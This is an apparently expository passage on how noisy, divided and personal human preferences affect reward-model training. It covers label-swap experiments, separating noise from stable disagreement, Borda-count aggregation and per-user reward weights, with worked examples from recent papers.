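Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels, which also revealed the tendency to favour length, tested how much an annotator's flipped answers could harm a reward model. It used about 160,000 of Anthropic's training pairs and tested two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on pairs with their original labels.

The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to chance only when half the labels were swapped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, by 33%.

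The Bradley–Terry model explains why wrong labels affect accuracy differently from the size of the gap between two rewards. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, and someone swaps 20% of the labels at random. A now wins in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of the records. The reward model can still rank the pair correctly, but the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62. For this pair, the gap would halve if about 23% of the labels were wrong, which is between Wu's two results.

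A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large change in the size of the scores, which reinforcement learning depends on. Wu also used the smaller gaps to explain why reward models trained on more corrupted labels chose worse responses. Each model picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on the original labels judged the choices. With half the labels swapped, the choice was no better than random, but the corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four.

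These swaps came on top of any mistakes already in the dataset. Wu estimates the existing noise at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. If both groups had the same usual answer to each comparison and chose against it equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each did so about 25% of the time. That rate would be lower if some of the disagreement came from stable differences in taste.

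Real flips also aren't spread evenly, because people presumably change their minds more often about close pairs. Wu tested the effect of uneven flips by swapping 30% of the labels in two other ways. Swapping the pairs with the smallest score gaps removed almost all of the reward model's signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close pairs.

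It is surprising that flipping labels on close pairs did the most damage. If annotators choose A over B 52% of the time, swapping every label changes that to 48%, which should hardly matter. Swapping the labels on a pair with a 95% preference changes it to 5%, which should do far more harm. The result held for both reward models, so it may reflect something about how they learn, but other researchers should repeat it before anyone treats it as established.

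### Choices that go round in a circle

A person can also answer each pair the same way every time and still contradict herself across pairs, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five bets. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each bet after that lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00.

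Participants saw each bet's chance of winning as a slice of a wheel, and the slices for neighbouring bets looked almost the same. Tversky expected people to ignore this small difference and choose the bigger prize. He expected them to choose the safer bet when they compared the two ends of the series, because the difference in chances would be obvious. Several participants showed this pattern over 20 repeats of each pair.

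Tversky picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers because their early choices suggested that they might choose in cycles, so the experiment shows that cycles can happen but not how common they are. Even that is less certain than it first seemed, because Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found clear evidence of cycles for only one of the eight.

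The annotator in the earlier example follows a similar rule, picking the shorter response unless she notices a difference in accuracy. The retest and swap experiments can't detect this, because they used separate pairs. A researcher would need to take three responses to one prompt and ask the same person about all three pairs.

Asking an annotator to judge each pair once isn't enough to show that her usual preferences are circular, because random flips also produce cycles. Suppose her usual order is A, then B, then C, and her flip rate is 0.2 for every pair. A single round of three choices will be circular 16% of the time. If she judges each pair five times and the researcher uses her majority answer, false cycles fall to about 5%. That takes 15 judgements for one prompt, while most pairs in a preference dataset are judged only once.

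## Noise, stable taste or no preference: what a forced choice cannot tell apart

Suppose 100 annotators each judge the two explanations of "per capita" once, and 50 of them pick A. At least three very different groups of people could have produced this result:

- Everyone wavers. Each annotator prefers one explanation when she answers, but which one depends on her mood or on what she happens to notice. Asked many times, she would pick A half the time.
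- Two camps disagree. Half of the annotators always prefer the calculation, and the other half always prefer the Latin.
- Nobody has a preference. All 100 annotators find the explanations equally good and press a button at random because the screen requires an answer.

A developer would want to treat these groups differently. If everyone wavers, it makes sense to average the answers and give the two responses similar scores. If there are two camps, the chatbot could adapt to each user. If nobody has a preference, the developer could drop the pair or ask a more specific question. But the dataset looks the same in all three cases, with 50 records for A and 50 for B.

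Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra answers would separate these cases. A developer could ask the same annotators again, or add a button for "no preference":

| Who the annotators are | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with herself | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
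| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Telling noise, stable taste and no preference apart requires both repeating comparisons with the same annotator and offering a "no preference" option. Repetition identifies stable tastes, but an annotator whose answer changes may be choosing noisily or have no preference. The extra option identifies annotators who would otherwise guess, but disagreement among the remaining choices could still come from noise or from stable differences in taste.

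### What anonymous choices determine

To cover less extreme cases, Saravanan and colleagues count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Let m be one annotator's average answer to a pair if she judged it many times. Someone who prefers A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time has an m of 0.5. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean of m across annotators. It equals the share of answers that favour A minus the share that favour B.
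- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same m and 1 if the group consists of two equal camps that never waver.
- α is the share of answers with no strict preference either way.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator with no preference who has to choose does so as if she were tossing a fair coin. The probability that a randomly selected annotator picks A is then

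P(A chosen) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. If the records don't show who made each choice, μ is all we can learn about the group from the share of choices for A.

The same problem affects pairs with a clear winner. If A wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4. Perhaps every annotator picks A seven times in ten, or 70% of them always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. Or 40% may prefer A while the other 60% have no preference, and half of that group picks A by chance. B then wins 30% of the comparisons although nobody prefers it.

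A lopsided result does narrow the possibilities. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the exact limits are

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If A wins 90% of the time, μ is 0.8, so at most 20% of answers can be given without a preference, and τ can be at most 0.36. If A wins 70% of the time, at most 60% of answers can be given without a preference, and τ can be at most 0.84.

Collecting more anonymous choices doesn't help distinguish two groups with the same μ, because both groups produce any given dataset with the same probability, however large it is. If the right response is to average for one group and personalise for the other, any rule based only on the dataset must be wrong at least half the time for one of the groups.

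### Subtracting one kind of disagreement from the other

Repeated questions reveal τ through a simple calculation. Code each recorded choice as +1 for A and −1 for B, and multiply two choices together. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so if D is the probability of disagreement, the average product is 1 − 2D. Rearranging gives

D = (1 − average product) / 2

For two different annotators chosen at random, the choices are independent and each averages μ. Their average product is μ², so

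D_between = (1 − μ²) / 2

Now suppose one annotator answers twice. Her two choices both average m, so their average product is m². Across all annotators, m² averages μ² + τ, because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

D_within = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

D_between − D_within = τ / 2

If different annotators disagree 50% of the time and one annotator disagrees with herself 10% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, so most of the disagreement is persistent. If both figures are 50%, τ is 0. In that case there are no groups with stable, opposing preferences, but τ doesn't show whether the annotators are all wavering or all guessing.

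Even a τ of 0.8 leaves some of this ambiguity. The figures fit either two equal camps in which everyone departs from their usual answer about 5% of the time, or a group in which 80% of annotators belong to two equal camps and always give the same answer, while the other 20% have no preference. A "no preference" button would distinguish the two, since nobody would press it in the first case and 20% would in the second.

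A developer will rarely have enough answers about one pair to estimate its τ, so it is more practical to estimate the average τ over many pairs. Suppose that, across several thousand pairs, different annotators disagree 30% of the time and the same annotator disagrees with herself 20% of the time. The average τ is then 0.2, and a third of the disagreement between annotators is persistent. This average could come from firm, evenly matched camps on a fifth of the pairs or from milder differences on all of them.

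Retest rates and rates of agreement between annotators can be compared only if they come from the same pairs and the same pool of annotators. Most published retest rates come from different projects than the published agreement rates, so subtracting one from the other would mean little.

### What "no preference" can cover

The share of annotators who press the extra button equals α in theory, but people differ in how readily they call a tie. A low share could mean either that most annotators have a preference or that they don't like to admit they have none.

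A single "no preference" button combines different answers. An annotator comparing two explanations of "per capita" might press it because they are equally good, or because she can't weigh the useful calculation in one against the memorable bit of Latin in the other. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button identifies only the total of these answers, and that separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare" would identify each share.

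If 20% of answers are "no preference", the same fifth of annotators may give that answer every time, or everyone may give it occasionally. Asking the same people to make the same comparison again, with "no preference" still an option, distinguishes these cases, just as it distinguishes stable disagreement between annotators from individuals changing their answers. It also shows whether people who often abstain lean towards A or B when they do choose.

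### When the assumptions fail

The calculation of τ assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on her first, apart from her stable tastes. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, her wavering will look like a firm preference. Suppose everyone wavers evenly between A and B, but 40% of the second answers are copied from memory. Annotators then disagree with themselves only 30% of the time, and the calculation gives a τ of 0.4 when the true value is 0. More generally, if a share r of second answers are copies, the estimate becomes

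τ + r(1 − μ² − τ)

A longer delay before repeating a comparison makes the annotator less likely to copy her earlier answer, but it changes what counts as a persistent preference. An annotator who is impatient all morning may pick the shorter response twice in an hour, which looks like a stable taste. If the repeat comes a year later, her taste may have changed, and the calculation will count that change as wavering.

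The fair-coin assumption can fail too. Suppose nobody has a preference, but everyone clicks the left button when undecided. If A is always on the left, it wins every comparison. If the interface gives each annotator a random order, A wins half the time, as it should, but the repeats can still mislead:

| Position of the responses on the repeat | One annotator disagrees with herself | Estimated τ |
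|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0% | 1 |
| Always swapped | 100% | −1 |
| New random order | 50% | 0 |

If the responses stay in the same places when a comparison is repeated, a group with no preferences looks exactly like one split into two camps with firm opposing preferences. Swapping the responses gives an impossible negative variance estimate, which would at least alert the developer. Only randomizing the order again gives the right answer.

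A developer can't use randomisation to remove annotators' tendency to settle ties by length. Suppose 35% of annotators prefer B, 15% prefer A, the longer response, and 50% have no preference. If 90% of those with no preference pick the longer response, A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though more than twice as many annotators prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer who doesn't know how annotators settle ties can't reliably infer even μ from anonymous choices.

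Their experiments used simulated annotators who follow the model's assumptions, not real people. They tried to sort 360 pairs by whether a developer should average out noise, personalise or ask a better question. Each pair had 512 ordinary choices. With up to 64 repeats and 64 answers that allowed "no preference", the method that used both kinds of extra answer reliably recovered all three categories, while methods that used only one confused some of them. The results confirm the algebra, but they can't show how often real annotators remember their answers or favour one side.

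The method also needs an unrealistic amount of data for individual pairs. The simulation used hundreds of choices per pair, and the formal guarantee requires far more. A 95% chance of the right decision on one pair, with a margin of 0.2 between each quantity and the developer's cutoff, requires about 15,300 ordinary choices, 3,800 repeats and 240 answers with the extra button. These numbers cover the worst case and greatly overstate what a developer would usually need, but the usual single judgement per pair is still far too few.

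### What annotators disagree about

Even a perfect estimate of τ wouldn't show why people disagree. Saravanan and colleagues stress that persistent disagreement may reflect different values, or only different interpretations of the task. The annotators who read "helpful" as informative, supportive or actionable would all contribute to τ, and so would someone who consistently picks the longer response without reading either.

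*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreement in real preference datasets. According to a summary by Saravanan and colleagues, this disagreement often comes from underspecified tasks, response style or refusals rather than from annotators' mistakes.

These causes of disagreement need different remedies. If a user writes "Tell me about Mercury", one annotator may want the planet and another the metal, so the chatbot could ask which the user means. The two explanations of "per capita" differ mainly in style, so personalisation might help. If annotators disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse to explain how to open a lock, the developer needs a policy.

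But knowing the cause of a disagreement doesn't show that it will persist. An annotator may always read "Mercury" as the planet, or she may read it as the metal after a chemistry question. Finding out would require asking her again.

### Hidden groups and rankings of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that choices between two responses, even across many pairs, aren't enough to discover groups of annotators with different preferences, and that annotators should compare at least three responses.

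A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and each of two populations contains two equal camps:

| Population | Half of the annotators rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, annotators split 50–50 on every pair, so anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish the populations, even though the best compromise is B in the first and A in the second. If annotators rank all three responses, a few rankings are enough to show which response is in the middle.

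A ranking helps because it records several comparisons by the same person. It shows that the annotator who put A above B also put B above C, a connection that separate anonymous records lose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, likewise describes two-way labels from different groups as impossible to disentangle without additional structure.

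Even with rankings, a developer needs to ask the same people again or make an assumption about noise. People who each rank A, B, C on some days and C, B, A on others can produce the same set of rankings as a population in which some people always give the first order and the rest always give the second. Assuming that each person's noise follows a standard model such as Plackett–Luce rules out the alternating people, because under that model nobody can switch between two opposite orders without ever giving another. But the data alone don't show that the assumption is true.

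Some developers try to infer the groups automatically. An algorithm tentatively assigns each annotator to a group, trains a model for each group, then revises the assignments and repeats. According to Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, this approach is complex, has no guarantee of success and needs extra assumptions to identify the groups at all.

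### What the annotator's identity adds

Shirali and colleagues consider a developer who doesn't need to know who belongs to which group and only wants one chatbot that does as well as possible on average. They ask whether anonymous choices can show which response has the higher average score.

A developer generally cannot tell from the percentage of comparisons a response wins whether it has the higher average score. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale and 20% prefer response B by 6. A wins about 59% of the comparisons, but the average score favours B by 0.4. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.34, A would also win about 59% of the time, but the average score would favour A.

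A developer might prefer to protect whoever is worst off instead of using an average as the goal. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages are goals that don't depend on arbitrary features of the scores. For example, adding 10 to all of one person's scores changes none of her choices, but it could change who counts as worst off.

However, averaging has a similar weakness. An alert annotator's score gaps are larger than those of a tired annotator with the same tastes, so the alert annotator would have more influence on the average.

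Very little information about identity is enough for a partial improvement. The developer needs only to know that two choices came from the same person, without knowing who that person is. If d is the average score gap between two responses and V is the variance of that gap across groups, the share of choices for A is approximately

P(A chosen) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and σ″ is its second derivative. Standard training leaves out the second term, so it treats a close result caused by strong opposing preferences as if everyone had only a weak preference. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual estimation methods can't recover V from anonymous choices. With linked choices, they estimate it from how much the probability of picking A varies across people. In the notation used earlier, their estimate is

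V ≈ τ / (4σ′(d)²)

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. A developer can therefore use the same persistent disagreement to correct the training objective.

The choices linked to one annotator can concern different prompts. A model learns from them how one person's answers to different questions tend to go together, then predicts how often someone would give the same answer if shown the same pair twice. This avoids the problem of annotators remembering their earlier answers, but the model may have to predict repeats without having any in its training data.

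The approximation also underestimates strong disagreement. For two equal camps with a flip rate of about 5%, τ is 0.8 and the formula gives a V of 3.2, but the true variance is 8.3 because the actual gaps are about 2.9 in either direction. This might partly explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results in simulations when they made the correction stronger than their theory implied.

A developer can recover the average exactly if someone from every group judges every pair. With such a dataset, Shirali and colleagues train only on the pairs where all the groups agree. This works because, under Bradley–Terry, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B depend on the sum of their score gaps between A and B.

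Suppose one group prefers A by 4 points and two groups each prefer B by 1. A's average lead is 0.67, but A gets only 51% of the groups' pooled choices. All three groups make the same choice about 8% of the time, and in 88% of those cases they choose A. Those are odds of e² to 1, which gives the correct total lead of 2 (4 − 1 − 1).

The drawback is that the developer discards the other 92% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct method of this kind that recovers the right answer must discard every case of disagreement. The developer could instead train a reward model for each group and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing the groups.

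The researchers tested the unanimous method on Anthropic's conversations with three kinds of simulated annotator, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. Reward models trained on ordinary anonymous choices matched the true average score's ordering on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous choices. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. These gains are modest, considering that the researchers had to keep sampling answers for each pair until all three simulated annotators agreed.

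### How pooled choices become a vote

When a developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices, the training method has to combine their preferences somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it does so according to the Borda count, a voting rule. In their version, a response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response:

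Borda count of A = average of P(A chosen over X), taken over all responses X

Given enough data, and if every pair is equally likely to appear, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts. This is because the best-fitting model must predict the right total number of wins for each response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong, so a response with more total wins gets a higher score.

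With only two responses, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students. A minority urgently need that information to work out how to afford college.

Suppose 80% of users prefer a response that omits the grant, by 1 unit of benefit, and the other 20% prefer one that mentions it, by 10 units. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units. But if everyone chooses consistently, the response that omits it wins 80% of comparisons and gets a score 1.39 higher. The majority's weak preference decides the result because each choice counts once, however much it matters to the person who made it.

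Inconsistent choices could help the minority here. If the majority cared so little that they picked the response without the grant only 60% of the time, that response would win just 48% of all comparisons. Noise in people's choices therefore carries some information about how strong their preferences are, as it did for Thurstone, and removing it could make the result worse.

With three or more responses, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A:

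| Response | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B | 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A | 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A | 0% against B | 20% |

Suppose most annotators prefer response A to response B, but the reward model scores B higher because everyone prefers B to a third response, C. If the developer had left out C, the model would have scored A higher, even though the annotators' preferences between A and B would be the same.

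Shirali and colleagues checked how often this kind of dependence could matter by estimating scores from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136 of them. These were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, so the rate in preference datasets could be quite different.

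The Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but narrowly beat both alternatives when the three groups' choices are pooled.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have a reason to answer dishonestly. In the example with five annotators, the three who prefer A could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. This would be hard for a paid annotator who sees isolated pairs and doesn't know how others will answer, but an organised group of users might manage it.

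Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, without labels showing which criterion applied to each choice, and it detected the conflict between the two criteria. Judging responses by the lower end of the range also made the model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

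A wide range of scores is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether groups of annotators disagree with each other or individual annotators waver. It can come from any "hidden context", Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which criterion she applied or a random fluctuation in her judgement.

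## Learning one person's preferences from few comparisons

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can try to predict each person's choices separately instead of averaging over people with different tastes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the benefit with a game in which a player picks a response either before or after learning who will judge it. Suppose half of the judges prefer A and half prefer B, and each judge picks their own favourite 90% of the time. A player who picks before learning who the judge is wins half the rounds, while one who picks afterwards wins 90%. If all the judges had the same tastes, knowing the judge wouldn't help.

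Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more choices than most people will ever make. A reward model usually needs thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). At a minute each, 5,000 comparisons would take one person 83 hours. Participants in PRISM had only 5.7 conversations each on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). Even with enough choices, the developer would have to pay to train and store a model for each person, as Shirali and colleagues point out.

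### Shared features, personal weights

The usual remedy is to learn from many people which features of a response can matter, and to learn from one person only how much each feature matters to her:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and u the person. A neural network computes the K feature scores φ, which are the same for everyone, and w_u is the person's short list of weights. As before, the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the person's scores for two responses into the probability that they prefer the first.

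Training has two stages. In the first, the developer adjusts the network and all the annotators' weights together to predict each annotator's choices, without anyone having to name the features. In the second, the developer freezes the network and fits only a new person's weights. This second stage is ordinary logistic regression, a well-understood problem in which the fitting procedure can't get stuck on a poor solution.

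Three groups proposed nearly the same model in early 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires a person's weights to be at least zero and add up to one. Someone who dislikes long responses can't have a negative weight for length, so the network has to learn a feature that rewards brevity. The rule also stops the developer from doubling all the weights of an unusually consistent annotator. Shenfeld and colleagues allow any weights but penalise large ones. Barreto and colleagues add a mathematical analysis of how many annotators the first stage needs.

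The learned features needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. A developer can blend the features differently, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each feature from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits the researchers had used to create the data.

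### What five choices can settle

Suppose the features are length, directness and caution, where a cautious response contains more warnings and hedges. An annotator compares five pairs. The table gives A's lead over B on each feature, in arbitrary steps:

| Pair | Length | Directness | Caution | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | B |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 | B |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | A |
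| 4 | 0 | +1 | 0 | A |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | A |

She may dislike long responses, with weights of −2.2 for length, 2.2 for directness and 0 for caution. Or she may not mind length but dislike warnings, with weights of 0, 2.2 and −2.2. Either set of weights gives each of her first four choices a 90% chance and the fifth a 50% chance. The probability of all five choices is about 33% under either set, so they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

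A's lead in length always equals its lead in caution, so only the sum of those two weights affects the predictions. This often happens in practice because warnings take up words. Weights of 1 for length and −3.2 for caution would fit equally well, but would mean that she likes long responses. Even a thousand more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which set of weights is right.

Her choices suggest that she likes directness, since the responses within pair 3 and within pair 4 differ only in that. But five choices are weak evidence even for that. Someone who clicked at random would pick the same side in pairs 1 and 2, and again in pairs 3 and 4, a quarter of the time.

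Fitting still returns a value for each weight. If the weights for length and caution sum to −2.2, a penalty on large weights like the one Shenfeld and colleagues use will split the sum equally, making each weight −1.1. A developer might then conclude that the annotator mildly dislikes both length and caution, but the equal split comes entirely from the penalty.

Lee and colleagues object to single numbers for this reason. Their method represents each person as a probability distribution, which narrows as she makes more choices. It also makes less confident predictions when the features that matter to her disagree about a pair:

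P(A chosen) ≈ σ(d / √(1 + πv/8))

Here σ is the logistic function, d is the score gap averaged across the features using her weights, and v is the variance of that gap across features. Suppose two features have equal weight, and one favours A by 3 while the other favours B by 1. Then d is 1 and v is 4, and the predicted chance that she chooses A is 65%, compared with 73% if v were 0.

Lee and colleagues report that their method predicts more accurately than four earlier personal methods on three benchmarks. However, v doesn't distinguish between a person whose tastes are unknown and one who firmly wants a balance of two qualities. Someone who has made hundreds of choices and always weighs the two equally would still get the less confident prediction.

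### Simulated people and real ones

Most of the evidence for personal reward models comes from simulated people. Barreto and colleagues simulated annotators who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs. The reward model was not given these features and had to learn its own. After ten choices from each of 500 new annotators, it predicted about 70% of their choices on unseen pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, were given the same choices in their prompts and did no better than chance.

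The researchers also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary shared reward model, but this did no better than the shared model alone. A developer therefore probably can't collect anonymous choices first and add personal weights later, because the network learns the features people disagree about only if the training data identify who made each choice.

The simulation suited personalisation. In its most divided version, people were equally likely to like or dislike each feature, so every pair split the population in half and no shared model could predict more than 50% of choices correctly. These annotators were also always consistent, and they chose by a weighted sum of features, as the method assumes people do.

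A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on real people's choices, as simulated annotators. With 50 choices from a new simulated annotator, the method matched or beat a shared model in most cases. But the researchers had removed every pair on which two or fewer of the simulated annotators disagreed with the majority, and those are the pairs where a shared model does best.

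Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method with language models that simulated 84 users, each with two traits such as a preference for concise responses. With fewer than ten choices per user, it separated preferred from rejected responses 10% to 15% better than a shared model did. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as many choices to do equally well. In a second simulation, the researchers compared the method with instructions that real PRISM participants had written for their own chatbots. Responses based on those instructions beat the standard ones 61.9% of the time, while responses based on five choices won 76.7% of the time and those based on ten won 80.2%. But language models standing in for the participants both made the choices and judged the results. A real participant's instructions might include wishes that were missing from the information given to the model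 standing in for her.

The same researchers studied 28 real volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which the researchers used to fit the weights, and then compared 15 personalised responses with GPT-4o's standard ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, presumably because personalisation helped some people much more than others.

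This result is encouraging because the features came from simulated users and still worked for real ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization. If nearly all the volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, a single rewrite for everyone could have won just as often. To find out, the researchers could have shown each volunteer some responses tailored to another volunteer.

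### Choices, clicks and spoken reasons

A developer can also show a language model some of a person's earlier judgements instead of using the weights. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 real, professional annotators, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. There were 21 annotators for each set and 100 pairs per annotator. The annotators could answer A, B or neutral.

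The interface recorded the annotators' clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Afterwards, they watched a replay and explained their reasoning aloud. A judgement took 56 or 57 seconds on average, and the explanation took about five more minutes. Recording the activity took no extra time.

He and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each annotator's answers to 60 further pairs, using between one and eight of her other judgements as examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time:

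| What the language model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Her choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Her choices and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Her choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons improved the predictions by 1.6 and 3.6 percentage points over choices alone. Screen activity made the predictions worse, but the language models received it as a raw list of events. A summary, such as how long she spent on each response, might have been more useful.

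The best recommended setting, with eight examples and spoken reasons, reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same language model without examples. The researchers picked this setting from 64 by its results on the test pairs, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new pairs.

Some of the improvement came from using the annotator's own examples. When the examples came from other annotators, average accuracy was 2.8 points lower for harmlessness and 4.4 points lower for helpfulness. But always predicting the annotator's most frequent answer, a much cruder method, did about as well as PersonaJudge. It was 1.9 points more accurate than PersonaJudge's average for harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate for helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

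He et al. emphasize the cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged a pair. PersonaJudge predicted the dissenting annotator's answer in 37% of these cases for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. Guessing at random would get 33%, and a method that predicts the majority answer would get zero.

The most stable trait found was how readily a person answers "neutral", which a forced choice would have hidden. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the share of neutral answers in one task correlated 0.73 with the share in the other. How predictable a person was correlated only 0.18 between the tasks. For helpfulness, the people who often answered "neutral" were also much harder to predict.

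Whether spoken reasons are worth the time depends on what else the annotator could do with it. The best setting used eight examples to predict whether she had a preference and eight to predict its direction, which requires at least 12 different judgements. Making 12 judgements with spoken reasons takes about 73 minutes, in which she could make 78 choices without reasons. The study by He and colleagues didn't compare the two. Their method improved little with more than four examples, but fitted weights might have gained more from the 78 choices. The four language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may learn more from the same examples.

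### Which pair to ask about next

The annotator who made the five choices may dislike length or caution. A developer who can ask her about only one more pair should pick one on which the two explanations disagree. The expected information in her answer measures how much it will help:

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the binary entropy function used earlier. The first term is the total uncertainty about her answer, and the second is the part that would remain even if the developer knew which explanation was right. If the two explanations are equally likely, the options compare as follows:

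| A compared with B | Picks A if she dislikes length | Picks A if she dislikes caution | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and less cautious | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Longer and equally cautious | 10% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| More direct (like pair 3) | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Longer, more direct and more cautious (like pair 5) | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

A developer shouldn't simply ask about the pair with the least predictable answer, as the last row shows. Nobody can predict what she will pick there, but her answer is equally likely under both explanations, so it can't be evidence for either. Her answer in the first row is just as hard to predict, but it will raise the probability of one explanation from 50% to 90%.

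Larger differences are more informative still. If A is two steps longer and two steps less cautious, the predictions are about 1% and 99%, and the expected information rises to 0.91 bits. A developer can ask a language model to write such a pair, but the responses might differ so much that the annotator reacts to their strangeness instead of their length and caution.

Shenfeld and colleagues use a related rule. They look for the pair whose score gap varies most across the weights that are still plausible, then have a language model write two responses that differ in that way. In their experiments, 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Their rule would make the same first choice from the pairs in the table. The two rules can disagree when every plausible set of weights favours the same response. For example, if the gap might be 5 or 9, it varies a lot, but she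 will almost certainly pick A either way, so the developer will learn almost nothing.

Both rules work only if the right explanation is among those we are considering. If she picked B in pairs 1 and 2 because A contained bad jokes, even a well-chosen question about length and caution will leave us confident in a wrong explanation.

### New pairs or repeats, one annotator or many

Suppose the developer asks about the first pair in the table and the annotator picks the shorter, more cautious response. Asking her about the same pair again would yield another 0.21 bits on average. If the model is right, so would asking about a new pair with the same differences in length and caution.

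In practice, asking about a new pair is more useful than repeating an old one. The annotator can't answer it from memory, and any quirk of the first pair, such as a bad joke, is unlikely to appear again. A new pair can also be about another feature. Repeats have no offsetting advantage for fitting the weights.

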